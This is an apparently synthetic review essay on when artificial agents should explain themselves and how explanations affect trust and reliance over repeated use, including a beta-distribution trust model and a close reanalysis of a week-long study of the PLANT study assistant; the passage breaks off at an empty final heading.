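# When to explain: the timing of explanations and trust in repeated human–agent interaction

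## Trust, reliance and explanation over repeated encounters

People revise their trust in an artificial agent over repeated use, as it succeeds and fails. An agent here is any system that advises a person or acts for one, such as a chatbot, a film recommender, a warehouse robot or an automated car. Designers often add explanations, hoping to maintain that trust or at least keep it sensible. Researchers who study the timing of explanations ask whether they help most at the first meeting, after a mistake, at intervals, on request, or every time. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from older work on automation in cockpits, ships and factories.

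We can introduce that vocabulary with the example of a commuter who uses a navigation app. Each morning the app suggests a route across town, and she decides whether to take it. The route is usually good, but one Thursday it leads her to a bridge that closed the night before, and she arrives at work forty minutes late.

### Trust, reliance and what the agent deserves

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) give one of the most widely cited definitions of trust: "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, hold that there is no trust without risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust.

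In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the agent feed the attitude of trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention turns into behaviour if circumstances allow. Perceived trustworthiness comes early in this chain and is the person's judgement of the agent's qualities, above all its competence. It can differ from actual trustworthiness, which is what the agent is really capable of. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that engineers can make a system reliable but cannot program the impression that people form of it. Reliance comes at the end of the chain and is what the person does with the agent's output, whether following, adjusting or rejecting it. The commuter judges that the app knows the traffic (perceived trustworthiness), feels that it will get her to work on time (trust), and turns left where the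 arrow points left (reliance).

This doesn't settle whether she should trust the app. Trust is warranted when it matches how well the agent performs, so that the person follows good outputs and rejects bad ones. Following the agent when it is wrong is over-reliance, and rejecting it when it is right is under-reliance. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after the navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers that could have helped them.

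Jacovi and Miller define warranted trust more strictly, as trust caused by the agent's trustworthiness. Suppose the app is good, but the commuter trusts it because its maps look attractive. Her trust matches its performance only by luck, and she would go on trusting it if an update ruined the routing. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted in this causal sense. The distinction matters more over many encounters than for a single decision, because agents and tasks change, and trust that rests on the wrong thing will not change with them. Jacovi and Miller also derive a test from the definition, which is to measure trust, make the agent better or worse, and measure trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. An experiment that varies an agent's accuracy is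 in effect this test.

### Why a questionnaire and behaviour can disagree

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it and reliance by observing what people do. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue that studies of explainable AI (XAI) confuse the two. They give the example of two teams that both said they were measuring trust. Lai and Tan counted how often people accepted a machine's verdict on whether a hotel review was genuine, while Cheng and colleagues used a survey scale to ask people about an admissions algorithm. Lai and Tan found that explanations had a positive effect and Cheng's team found no effect, but these results may not conflict, because the first team measured reliance and the second measured trust.

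A common measure of reliance is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person then travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the commuter expects a 40-minute drive, the app shows 60 minutes and she plans for 45, the weight she gives the app's estimate is 5/20, or 0.25. She could still honestly tick "I trust this app".

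People's trust ratings are only loosely related to how much they rely on a system. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the literature and found that the correlation between the two across people was on average quite low. Making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of .425 between scores on a trust scale and following an AI's advice, which leaves about four fifths of the variation in advice-taking unaccounted for.

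People may not use a system they trust because they lack the time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit, Lee and See note. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reports experiments in which people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. A local who trusts a navigation app may ignore it because she knows the back streets, while a visitor who distrusts it may follow it because he has no other guide. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but shifted their judgements by similar amounts for either.

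Scharowski, Perrig and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most widely used trust questionnaire on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI at work. It is meant to measure one thing, but the answers fell into two factors, trust and distrust. So an error might raise distrust while leaving trust nearly intact, and a single total score would not separate the two.

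Behavioural measures also need careful interpretation. If the commuter was already going to take the ring road when the app proposed it, her agreement does not show whether she relies on the app. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. In 20 of them, participants decided first, saw the advice, and then decided again. This order lets researchers see whether people who start out wrong switch when the advice is right, and whether people who start out right keep their decision when the advice is wrong. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust scores do not necessarily show either.

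### Global and local explanations

A global explanation describes how the agent works in general, and a local explanation describes why it produced one particular output. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, distinguish the two by whether the explanation has to cover every outcome the model can give or a single one. For example, "Routes come from the current speed of phones on each road" is global, while "This route avoids the High Street because of roadworks" is local. The difference constrains timing, since a global explanation can come before the agent has done anything, whereas a local one needs an actual or planned output to explain.

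Either kind of explanation can be plausible but untrue. Many modern models are too complex to read directly, so developers often build a simpler model that approximates the first and take the explanation from that. Rosenfeld and Richardson use "faithfulness" to mean how closely the logic of such an explanation resembles that of the original model. They distinguish this from justification, which argues that a decision is correct but need not reveal how the model reached it. People are not well placed to notice when an explanation is untrue. Papagni, de Pagter and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial agents’ explainability to support trust*, observe that people who want an explanation tend to look for a plausible account of the likely causes, not necessarily the true one. If the app attributes Thursday's route to light traffic when the real cause was an out-of-date map, the explanation sounds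 sensible but gives the commuter the wrong idea of when the app will fail next.

It is unclear whether explanations raise trust. Everett and colleagues call the evidence mixed, and in Raees and Papangelis's tally, the common example-based and feature-based explanations had no effect on appropriate reliance. Timing is one of several possible reasons for the mixed results.

### Two meanings of timing

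"When to explain" can refer to a point in a series of encounters (at first use, during routine use, or after something has gone wrong) or to a point within one encounter (before, alongside or after the output). The two vary independently. After the closed bridge, the app could explain the failure on Thursday while the commuter sits in the queue, or on Friday before it shows the new route. Both explanations come after an error, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to have the same effect.

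The bridge example is a trust violation, an event that lowers a person's trust in the agent. Trust repair is either the recovery of trust that may follow or a measure meant to restore it. An expectation violation is broader and covers any mismatch between what the person expected and what the agent did, including an odd detour that turns out to be quicker.

Experiments compare some half a dozen policies for the place in the series:

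| Policy | When the explanation appears | What it takes to run |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Before or during first use | Knowing that the user is new |
| After errors | Once the agent has failed | A way to detect the failure |
| At intervals | Every so many trials or days | A schedule |
| Always | With every output | The user's attention every time |
| On request | When the person asks | A person who sees a reason to ask |
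| When trust seems low | When an estimate of trust drops | A running estimate of trust |

Papagni and colleagues propose a combination in which the agent explains at the start and after surprises, and on request in between. Explaining after errors is easy in a laboratory, where the experimenter planned the errors, but harder outside it, since an agent that could detect its own mistake could often have avoided it. Explaining when trust seems low depends on trust predicting what people do next. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) set out to test this by asking people about their trust after each problem and relating their answers to their behaviour on the next one. The hypothesis was that high trust leads to over-reliance and low trust to under-reliance.

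Explanation policies are hard to compare because they differ in more than timing. "Always" delivers many more explanations than "at the start", so a difference between their results may come from the number of explanations rather than when they are given. Under "on request", people choose whether to receive explanations, and those who ask may have been more suspicious to begin with.

### How the experiments work and how to read them

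A trial is one decision or task with the agent. A session is one sitting, which may include many trials, and a study may spread its sessions over days. One study, for example, gave people a study assistant for a week. The agent is often simulated, and 7 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used no real AI. In a simulation, the experimenter writes the agent's outputs in advance, including its errors, so that every participant sees the same failure at the same point. This makes the interaction less realistic and often lowers the stakes.

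*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) uses such a design. Its 218 participants saw six applicants' CVs, each with an algorithm's suitability score, and rated how well each applicant suited a job. The researchers had set the scores beforehand, making three accurate and three 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a local explanation, a bar chart showing how grades, experience and skills had affected the score. When the score was too low, the chart was wrong in the same direction. For example, it could show an above-average final grade as strongly lowering the score, an error participants could catch by checking the chart against the CV.

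Explanation was a between-subjects factor, so each person either got the charts or did not. Accuracy was a within-subjects factor. Everyone saw both good and bad scores and served as their own comparison. Within-subjects designs need fewer people, but one condition can affect responses to the next, so the team shuffled which block of three came first. Timing policies are better suited to between-subjects designs because people remember explanations they have already seen. Participants answered one question about trust after each applicant and a longer scale after each block, a common compromise between detecting every change in trust and tiring participants.

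Trust averaged 2.97 out of 5 for accurate scores and 2.53 for inaccurate ones. Having an explanation was almost uncorrelated with trust (−.04), but it did affect behaviour. Participants who saw explanatory charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than participants who did not, while the charts made no difference for accurate scores. A researcher using only the trust questionnaire would have missed this effect. It was found in an exploratory analysis, after the team's main hypothesis about explanations had failed. Because participants rated each applicant only once, closeness to the score could partly reflect agreement that was there anyway, though random assignment to the charts makes that an unlikely source of the difference between groups.

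That result is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (explanation) depended on the level of another (accuracy). Studies of repeated use look for an interaction with time as the second factor. Suppose two groups rate their trust from 1 to 7 on day one and day five, and the agent makes an error in between. Trust falls from 5.2 to 5.0 in the group with explanations and from 5.2 to 4.2 in the group without them. The interaction is the difference between the two changes, (5.0 − 5.2) − (4.2 − 5.2) = 0.8, and it means that explanations reduced the loss of trust. If trust in the group with explanations had instead fallen from 5.7 to 4.7, explanations would have raised trust by half a point on both days without reducing the loss, which is a main effect without an interaction. To show an interaction, a study has to compare the two drops directly, because a drop can be statistically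 significant in one group and not in the other even when the drops don't differ significantly.

Even a solid interaction between explanation and time may not show when explanations should be given. If the explained group saw explanations on all five days, the 0.8 shows that having them mattered more later on, but not whether a single explanation on the day of the error would have worked as well. Only an experiment that varies when the explanation is given can settle that. The trust ratings also need to be compared with the agent's record. If the agent was getting half its answers wrong by day five, the group whose trust fell judged it more accurately.

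## The proposal to explain at the start and after surprises

Papagni and colleagues propose giving explanations at the start, after surprises and otherwise on request. This schedule is meant for non-experts, who usually get no training before they meet an agent. Papagni and colleagues base it on earlier research rather than an experiment of their own, and their reasoning starts from what people do when they trust.

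### Trust as a prediction

On this account, trust is based on a prediction that the agent will do a particular job. If a film recommender has made good suggestions for a year, users have reason to trust its film suggestions, but not to let it plan a holiday.

After many encounters, people can predict what an agent will do from its record. At first use there is no record, and Papagni and colleagues name two things people rely on instead. One is their disposition towards technology, which can be anything from technophobia to very high hopes. The other is the reputation of whoever makes or supplies the agent. Someone who trusts her bank, for example, may extend that trust to the bank's new chatbot. Suspicion can also spread from the agent to its maker. Google's Duplex, an assistant that books appointments by phone, speaks with human-sounding "ums" and "ahs". Critics objected that people might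 not know they were talking to a machine, and they doubted Google's intentions as well as the product.

Neither disposition nor reputation depends on how well this particular agent works, so trust at first use can be too high or too low. This is the argument for explaining at the start. Papagni's dissertation, *Explainable artificial agents* (2022), restates the argument and suggests that an opening explanation can substitute for the interactions the person hasn't yet had.

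If the agent then performs well, trust turns into what Papagni and colleagues call confidence, an expectation that things will go as usual, which no longer involves a decision. In her second month with the navigation app, our commuter drives without weighing up whether to trust it. She also has little reason to wonder how the app picks its routes, so explanations become largely superfluous. The dissertation goes a little further and calls them "superfluous if not even damaging" at this stage. The evidence for this is thin. Papagni and colleagues cite a study of an AI symptom checker in which explanations seemed to do less for trust when people already knew the disease well, as many do with migraine, but their argument depends on familiarity with the agent rather than the subject.

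When the app does something unexpected, the commuter has to ask whether her idea of it was right in the first place. This can happen even when the app has made no mistake, because an error and a clever detour may look the same to her. An actual error is likely to damage her trust more. Papagni and colleagues cite an experiment by Robinette's team in which a robot guided people out of a risky situation. When the robot failed, people reported less trust in it and were less inclined to follow it later. The experiment doesn't show whether a surprising but correct act would also have reduced trust in the robot.

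### What each explanation should contain

The opening explanation should mainly tell the person what the agent is for. Papagni and colleagues adopt older advice to treat everyone as a novice at this point, so the agent shouldn't guess what the person already believes about it. Their example is a robot that approaches customers in a shopping mall. A customer who has never seen one needs to know what it does, why she should trust it and how far. Because an opening explanation covers how far to trust the agent, it can lower an enthusiast's trust as well as raise a sceptic's.

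After a surprise, people usually want to know why the agent did this rather than what they expected, so the explanation has to say what caused the difference. Papagni and colleagues imagine a rescue robot that leads people through a burning building towards the service stairs, although the main staircase is closer. The robot should tell them at once that its sensors have detected heat or rubble on the main stairs, and show a map or a picture if someone still hesitates. In this case the robot is right, and the explanation prevents a loss of trust. If the robot had been wrong, the explanation would have to restore trust by giving people some basis for judging whether it will make the same mistake again.

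In the vocabulary of the previous section, the opening explanation is mostly global and the later one is local.

Papagni and colleagues would keep explanations available in between, even if they are superfluous, because people get curious and sometimes learn something from an explanation they didn't strictly need. Another reason, which seems to me at least as good, is that people can ask about surprises the agent hasn't detected. This depends on people actually asking, and experiments on baggage screening give some evidence on how often they do.

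An agent that has made a mistake could also apologise, deny the mistake or offer compensation. Papagni and colleagues prefer explanation for two reasons. It works both at the start and after an error, so the designer needs only one strategy, and people learn from it why the error happened, which they would not learn from an apology. The first reason doesn't show which strategy restores more trust. The second is stronger if the goal is warranted trust. An apology for the closed bridge might restore the commuter's trust without giving her any reason to think that tomorrow's route will be better. But an agent could both apologise and explain, and the paper has no data comparing the two strategies.

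### Why the need for explanation should fall

Researchers in automated planning, who study how agents choose sequences of actions, have arrived at a similar schedule. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) treats an explanation as a way to correct a person's model of the agent and its task. People want an explanation when behaviour doesn't fit their model, even if the behaviour is excellent, as when a toddler makes the best possible chess move.

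In one example, a robot searches a damaged building while a commander watches from outside with an old map. She believes that one passage is blocked and another is clear, but the robot has found the reverse, so its best route looks foolish on her map. The robot can make the route look sensible by telling her those two facts, without describing its whole plan. Once she has corrected her map, the same route needs no explanation the next day. She needs less explanation as her model improves, and ideally the two would cooperate without words, like people who have worked together for years.

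Sreedharan and colleagues give a second reason for the decline, which is that we demand fewer explanations from those we trust. The two reasons have different implications for warranted trust. The commander would still notice a bad route if she has stopped asking because her map is now accurate, but she might let one pass if she has stopped because she trusts the robot. Requests fall in both cases, so a designer can't take the drop as a sign that the explanations have made her map accurate.

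Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, turn the argument into a calculation. Their robot works under a supervisor who watches it less often the more she trusts it. In each task it can do what she expects, with an explanation if necessary, or follow its own lowest-cost plan. Doing what she expects has a higher cost but raises trust by one level. The lowest-cost plan also raises trust if the supervisor isn't watching and finds the job done, but if she is watching, it may surprise her and lower her trust. The robot looks for the policy with the lowest long-run cost. With four levels of trust, the best policy under most of the settings they tried was to do what she expects at the two lower levels and follow the lowest-cost plan at the two upper ones.

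They also recruited 79 people to test this policy. Each participant supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds and chose in each round whether to watch it or earn extra points by labelling images. The analysis excluded anyone who watched in three rounds or fewer. By the last round, trust on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.74 under the policy, 0.55 when the robot chose between the two kinds of plan at random, and 0.39 when it always followed its own lowest-cost plan. The policy also had a lower total cost than always following the expected plan.

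The experiment supports early explanations only indirectly. Its "expected" plans were longer routes that made sense on the map participants had seen, and the robot followed them without explaining anything. The result therefore shows that early predictability helps, and extending it to early explanations is an extrapolation. The policy also saves money partly because a supervisor who trusts the robot stops watching it. That is harmless as long as the robot's model of the task is correct, which Zahedi and colleagues assume. They add that a robot that might be wrong shouldn't try to win complete trust.

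### Where the proposal is weak

Papagni and colleagues say that their arguments need experimental tests, and the same group later ran one with a study assistant that fails once.

A harder problem is that a plausible explanation can be false, as when the app described earlier cites light traffic but the real cause is an out-of-date map. The proposal makes this problem worse in one respect, because it gives explanations just when people are revising their idea of the agent. A false explanation after an error could restore the commuter's trust and leave her with the wrong idea of when to expect the next error.

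Papagni and colleagues respond that people should be able to question an explanation. The agent could answer follow-up questions, or the person could check the explanation for inconsistencies in a separate examination phase. I think this helps with explanations that contradict themselves. It helps much less when an explanation is false but consistent, because the answers come from the same source as the explanation.

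Sreedharan and colleagues offer a more demanding standard, called soundness. If a bank's system refuses a loan, citing a lack of collateral, and the applicant then provides some, the system should reverse the refusal. If it doesn't, the lack of collateral was not the real reason. They contrast sound explanations with ones that merely satisfy people, and warn against training a system to produce whatever explanations make its users happy. Soundness is a good standard for developers, who can change an input and run the system again, but the commuter can't remove the roadworks to check whether the app's recommendation would change.

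The schedule also has a gap, because surprise triggers the later explanations and an agent can be wrong without surprising anyone. Suppose a fault in the app makes every route to work ten minutes longer than necessary. The commuter has got used to the journey, so nothing surprises her and she never gets an explanation. She could ask for one, but by this phase people have stopped asking. The schedule therefore seems better suited to protecting trust than to making sure that the trust is warranted.

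### The argument as a beta model

The proposal says when explanations should help but not by how much, so it can't tell us whether the opening explanation or the one after an error does more. For that we need a model in which trust is a number. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, provide a simple one based on the beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a quantity between 0 and 1. The model keeps two running totals, α for evidence in the agent's favour and β for evidence against it, and predicts that

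trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds an amount s to α, and each failure adds an amount f to β. The starting values of α and β represent the person's attitude before she has seen the agent do anything, which reflects her disposition and the agent's reputation. If f is larger than s, a failure generally counts for more than a success. Because the totals keep growing, each new event moves trust less than the one before.

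As an invented example, suppose the commuter starts with α = 6 and β = 2, and that s = 1 and f = 4. Her initial trust is 6/8, or 0.75. Three good routes raise it to 9/11, or 0.82, and the closed bridge then lowers it to 9/15, or 0.60.

Suppose that an opening explanation is worth two successes, so it adds 2 to α before the first trip. This roughly follows Papagni's idea that explanations can stand in for missing interactions. Suppose also that an explanation after the error halves the weight of the failure, so f is 2.

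| Explanation | At the start | After three successes | After one failure | Further successes needed to return to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 9 |
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 7 |
| After the error | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 1 |

After the error, the later explanation leaves trust higher than the opening one does, but only because of the numbers I chose. If the opening explanation were worth five successes instead of two, it would leave trust at 0.70 after the failure and win narrowly. It would also win narrowly if it were still worth two successes but the later explanation reduced the weight of the failure by only a quarter. The ranking depends on how much each explanation is worth, which experiments have to measure.

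The model does show some things that don't depend on these particular values. One is that the benefit of an opening explanation wears off. With an agent that succeeds a fraction r of the time, Guo and Yang show that trust eventually settles at

r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

The level at which trust settles doesn't depend on the starting values. If the app is right 90% of the time, the commuter's trust settles at 0.69 with or without an opening explanation. If she gets an explanation after every error, and each explanation halves f for that error, her trust settles at 0.82.

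The higher figure is better only if the app warrants that much trust. If we read trust as an estimate of how often the app is right, warranted trust is 0.90, so both figures are too low and the explanations have brought her closer to the truth. But explanations that reduced f to 0.5, half the weight of a success, would raise her trust to 0.95, which is too high. The formula gives exactly r only when successes and failures count equally.

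An opening explanation might also work without raising trust at the start. Suppose it makes the commuter surer of her first impression, doubling both totals to α = 12 and β = 4. Her initial trust is still 0.75, but after three successes and a failure it is 15/23, or 0.65, about the same as with the opening explanation in the table. An experimenter who measured trust only at the start would miss this effect.

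### How well the model fits people

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. The drones flagged possible threats in images with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model learned from a person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, and predicted the rest. Its predictions were off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for adapted versions of two older models. For most people f was larger than s, as in the example. The model didn't suit some people whose trust kept swinging up and down, or four who reported almost no trust whatever the drones did.

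The setting also made trust easier to model. Every trial was a clear success or failure, people learned the result immediately, and the drones never got better or worse. Guo and Yang list all three as limitations. A navigation app's advice is harder to judge, because a driver rarely learns how long the other route would have taken.

A larger experiment partly supports this picture but also complicates it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported how accurate they now expected it to be. Expected accuracy is one of the beliefs that trust draws on, though it is not quite trust itself. People who were more disposed to trust automation began with higher expectations,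 as Papagni and colleagues would predict. Expectations then moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they would under a beta model that weights successes and failures equally.

Expectations also carried over from one task to the next. People who ended a task with an expectation ten points higher started the next one with an expectation three to four points higher, even though the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. So trust is less specific to each job than the argument about purpose implies, and an opening explanation for a new job may have to correct an expectation formed in the old one.

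In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same three researchers looked at individual reports and found that 67% didn't change at all after feedback. Average learning was slow partly because it combined many reports that didn't change with fewer that changed a good deal. A report was more likely to change the further the outcome was from what the person had expected. This fits the claim that surprise reopens the question, and it suggests that the smooth curve of the beta model describes an average better than it describes any one person. But a report can stay the same while the belief behind it shifts slightly, since few people bother to move a slider from 70 to 71.

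*A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023) objects more generally that predicting trust from an agent's reliability alone neglects much of what human trust involves. This limit matters for the proposal to explain after surprises. When the app takes an odd detour that turns out to be quicker, the beta model counts a success and trust goes up. Papagni and colleagues think the same detour could lower trust if nobody explains it. To represent that, the model would need to record what the commuter expected and whether she understood what happened, as well as whether she got to work on time.

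## Seven days with a study assistant that fails once

The Vienna group behind the proposal also ran the experiment that comes closest to testing it. In *Trust Development and Explainability*, Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues (2024) followed 171 people who used a study assistant called PLANT for a week. The assistant worked well, except that it failed on the fourth day for some participants. About half the participants had access to explanations. Trust seems to have recovered faster after the fault among those who did, although the researchers count that hypothesis as unsupported.

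### A week with PLANT

On each of seven working days, participants studied a text about an emerging technology and took a five-minute quiz of five multiple-choice questions on it. PLANT picked out the passages worth studying. Its selection could appear as highlights in the full text, a summary with an audio version, bullet points or an infographic, and each participant kept the same format all week. The full text was always available, so anyone who doubted PLANT could ignore its selection and read more.

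PLANT contained no AI. The researchers chose the passages by hand and told participants that language-processing algorithms had chosen them, a method called Wizard of Oz. Participants thought they were testing a beta version for its developers. The study took place in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT, when software that summarises text was still a fairly abstract idea to most participants.

Each person was randomly assigned to one of four groups. In two of them, PLANT was right all week. In the other two, it recommended the wrong passages on day 4 and was right on the other six days. Throughout the week, one group in each pair could open a short description of how PLANT's algorithms produced recommendations, and the other group had no explanation.

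After the fault, the faulty group with explanations also got a notice that one of PLANT's language models had malfunctioned and that the problem was solved for the coming quizzes. If they clicked "More Information", they could read about the cause and see which passages PLANT had wrongly recommended and which it should have chosen. The faulty group without explanations got no message and had to work out from the quiz that something had gone wrong.

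Keeping people in the study was hard. In a pilot with one text a week for seven weeks, only 13 of 75 participants finished, even though finishers could win one of ten €200 prizes. For the main study, the team shortened the schedule to seven days and paid €35 for completing all the questionnaires, plus 50 cents per correct answer, and 171 of 205 finished. (TU Wien's project page, *Trust in Automated Personal Assistants*, gives 184 participants, which matches the pilot's 13 finishers plus the main study's 171.) The analysis covers only finishers, and Zafari and colleagues don't break down the 34 dropouts by group. Some may have left because of the fault, though leaving meant losing the pay.

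### What the daily questionnaire measured

After each quiz, participants answered twelve questions adapted from the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, which was developed to measure trust in robots. Each question asks what percentage of the time the agent does something, such as "perform exactly as instructed", so scores run from 0 to 100. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust questionnaires, points out that this differs from the usual method of asking people about their own attitudes. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, similarly describe the scale as measuring trust through objective features of the robot. In Lee and See's terms, the scale measures something closer to perceived trustworthiness than to trust.

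That affects how we should interpret a fall in the score. If someone has just watched PLANT pick the wrong passages and now gives a lower figure for how often it performs as instructed, she is partly just reporting what happened, and she might still plan to use it the next day.

The notice could also have affected some answers directly. The short version of the scale, as listed in HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), includes "provide feedback" and "communicate with people", and PLANT had just done both for the group that received the notice. Zafari and colleagues removed two items that applied only to physical robots. If they kept the feedback and communication items, a participant could have given PLANT a higher score without expecting better recommendations. The database also rates the scale lower because the paper that introduced it reported no factor analysis or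 reliability figure, so there is little evidence that the items measure one thing.

### Before the fault

The first hypothesis was that explanations would raise initial trust. On day 1, trust averaged 86.15 in the groups with explanations and 84.99 in the groups without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.56). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported t value, runs from about −3 to +5 points, so a large boost is unlikely.

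This is a weaker test of opening explanations than it looks. Papagni and colleagues wanted the opening explanation mainly to tell people what the agent is for, but PLANT's homepage introduced the system to everyone, so the groups without explanations lacked only an account of the algorithms. The first questionnaire also came after the first quiz, when PLANT had already succeeded once and people could judge it by its performance. Some people who could open the explanation didn't, according to an earlier manuscript of the study in Papagni's dissertation.

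Zafari and colleagues offer two further reasons. First, the explanation was global, and earlier research suggests that local explanations increase trust more. Second, participants knew that university researchers were running the study, which may have made them trust PLANT before it had done anything. The experiment can't confirm the second reason because the same university ran the study for all four groups, but averages were around 85 out of 100, which left little room for an explanation to raise them.

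Explanations may also have had an effect that the averages don't show. Ratings on day 1 were less spread out with explanations than without them (standard deviations of 10.99 and 14.32). An explanation that made enthusiasts more cautious and reassured sceptics would produce this pattern without changing the mean, which is roughly what a good opening explanation should do. But Zafari and colleagues didn't test the difference in spread, and a few very low ratings in the groups without explanations could account for it.

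Zafari and colleagues' second hypothesis was that explanations would make no difference while the agent was reliable. To test it, they compared the two groups whose PLANT never failed. Over the seven days they found no significant effect of explanation (p = 0.20) and no sign that its effect changed with time (p = 0.86), although the group with explanations was about three points higher on each of days 3, 4 and 5. They count the hypothesis as supported.

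That seems too generous. With 89 people in the comparison, the study could easily have missed a real difference of a few points. The second hypothesis in the earlier manuscript was almost the reverse, that explanations would make trust grow faster, and there the lack of a difference counted against it. The data fit the idea that explanations become unnecessary once an agent works well, but do little to confirm it.

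### The size of the fall

Zafari and colleagues give these mean trust scores for the days around the fault. The last two columns show the change from one day to the next.

| Group | People | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 3 to 4 | Day 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with explanation | 37 | 89.48 | 88.67 | 89.18 | −0.81 | +0.51 |
| Correct, without explanation | 52 | 86.61 | 85.23 | 85.69 | −1.38 | +0.46 |
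| Faulty, with explanation | 46 | 83.87 | 73.40 | 84.77 | −10.47 | +11.37 |
| Faulty, without explanation | 36 | 84.65 | 75.76 | 79.68 | −8.89 | +3.92 |

On day 4, trust averaged 74.44 across the two faulty groups and 86.66 across the two correct ones. The difference is significant and supports the third hypothesis, that a faulty recommendation lowers trust. But the 12-point gap somewhat overstates the effect, because the faulty groups were already 3.6 points lower on day 3, before the fault. From day 3 to day 4, trust fell by 9.8 points in the faulty groups and 1.1 in the correct ones, so the fault lowered trust by about 8.6 points, which is also significant (p < 0.001).

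According to the published order of texts, the correct and faulty groups read different texts on day 4, and the correct groups read the correct version of the faulty text later in the week. The list has eight texts for seven quizzes, so it may contain a mistake. A harder text could explain a little of the fall, but probably not nine points of it.

By Jacovi and Miller's test, at least some of the trust was warranted, because it fell when the agent got worse. It is harder to say whether the level of trust was right. People whose PLANT had a perfect record gave it about 87 rather than 100, so we can't read the scores as estimates of accuracy, even though PLANT had been correct on three days out of four here and its score of 74.44 is close to 75%.

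### Did explanations speed up the recovery?

The fourth hypothesis was that trust would increase more after the malfunction in the group that received explanations. PLANT was right again on day 5, and trust rose to 84.77 with explanations and 79.68 without. Zafari and colleagues ran three tests of this hypothesis, and their results don't all agree.

One test compares the two groups on day 5 alone, so it doesn't measure how much either group had changed by then. The gap of 5.09 points was not significant (p = 0.19), and the 95% interval implied by the test runs from about −3 to +13.

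The main effect of explanation, which compares the groups' averages over days 4 and 5 together (79.1 and 77.7), was far from significant (p = 0.71). We would expect this even if explanations repaired trust, because a group that is slightly lower than the other on one day and higher on the next will have a similar average.

The average gain was 11.37 points with explanations and 3.92 without. The difference of 7.45 points, tested as the interaction between explanation and time, was significant, F(1, 80) = 5.21, p < 0.05, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 14 points.

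The hypothesis was about the increase in trust, so the interaction is the right test. Zafari and colleagues nevertheless call the hypothesis unsupported and speak of a trend, apparently because they gave more weight to the day-5 comparison and the main effect. This is too strict for the hypothesis as they worded it.

However, the group with explanations began its recovery from a lower score, 73.40 against 75.76. Of its 7.45-point advantage in gains, 2.36 points only closed that gap, and the other 5.09 put it ahead. A group that happens to score low one day will tend to bounce back the next without any help, so researchers usually adjust for each person's starting score, here the one from day 4. If each extra point on day 4 went with, on average, between zero and one extra point on day 5, the adjusted effect would be between 5.1 and 7.5 points. Zafari and colleagues don't report such an analysis.

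Chance could easily have produced the lower starting point. The two groups with explanations had the same kind of experience up to day 3, apart from the order of the texts, and they still differed by 5.6 points that day, which is more than the gap between the two faulty groups on day 5.

The notice might also have lowered trust on day 4. Zafari and colleagues don't state whether people saw it before or after they filled in that day's questionnaire. If they saw it before, they learned from it that PLANT had failed, while people in the other faulty group might have blamed the quiz. Part of the larger gain would then be recovery from a drop that the notice had caused. We can avoid this problem by measuring from day 3, before the fault. By day 5, trust was 0.9 points above its day-3 level with explanations and 5.0 points below it without, a difference of 5.9 points. The article has no significance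 test for this comparison.

In the earlier manuscript, the same team concluded that the repair hypothesis was supported. They tested each faulty group separately and found a significant gain with explanations (10.71 points, p < 0.001) and a non-significant one without (p = 0.10). As the first section explained, this doesn't show that the two gains differ. The published article reports the right test, with a significant result, but its conclusion is less favourable to the hypothesis.

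This is modest evidence that people recovered their trust faster with explanations. It comes from one pair of days and 82 people, and a second experiment could plausibly find no effect.

The pattern also differs from the beta model in the previous section, where an explanation after an error made trust fall less. With PLANT, trust fell slightly more in the group with explanations, then returned to its previous level a day later. It looks more as if people stopped counting the failure once they had read that the problem was solved.

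### What the message contained

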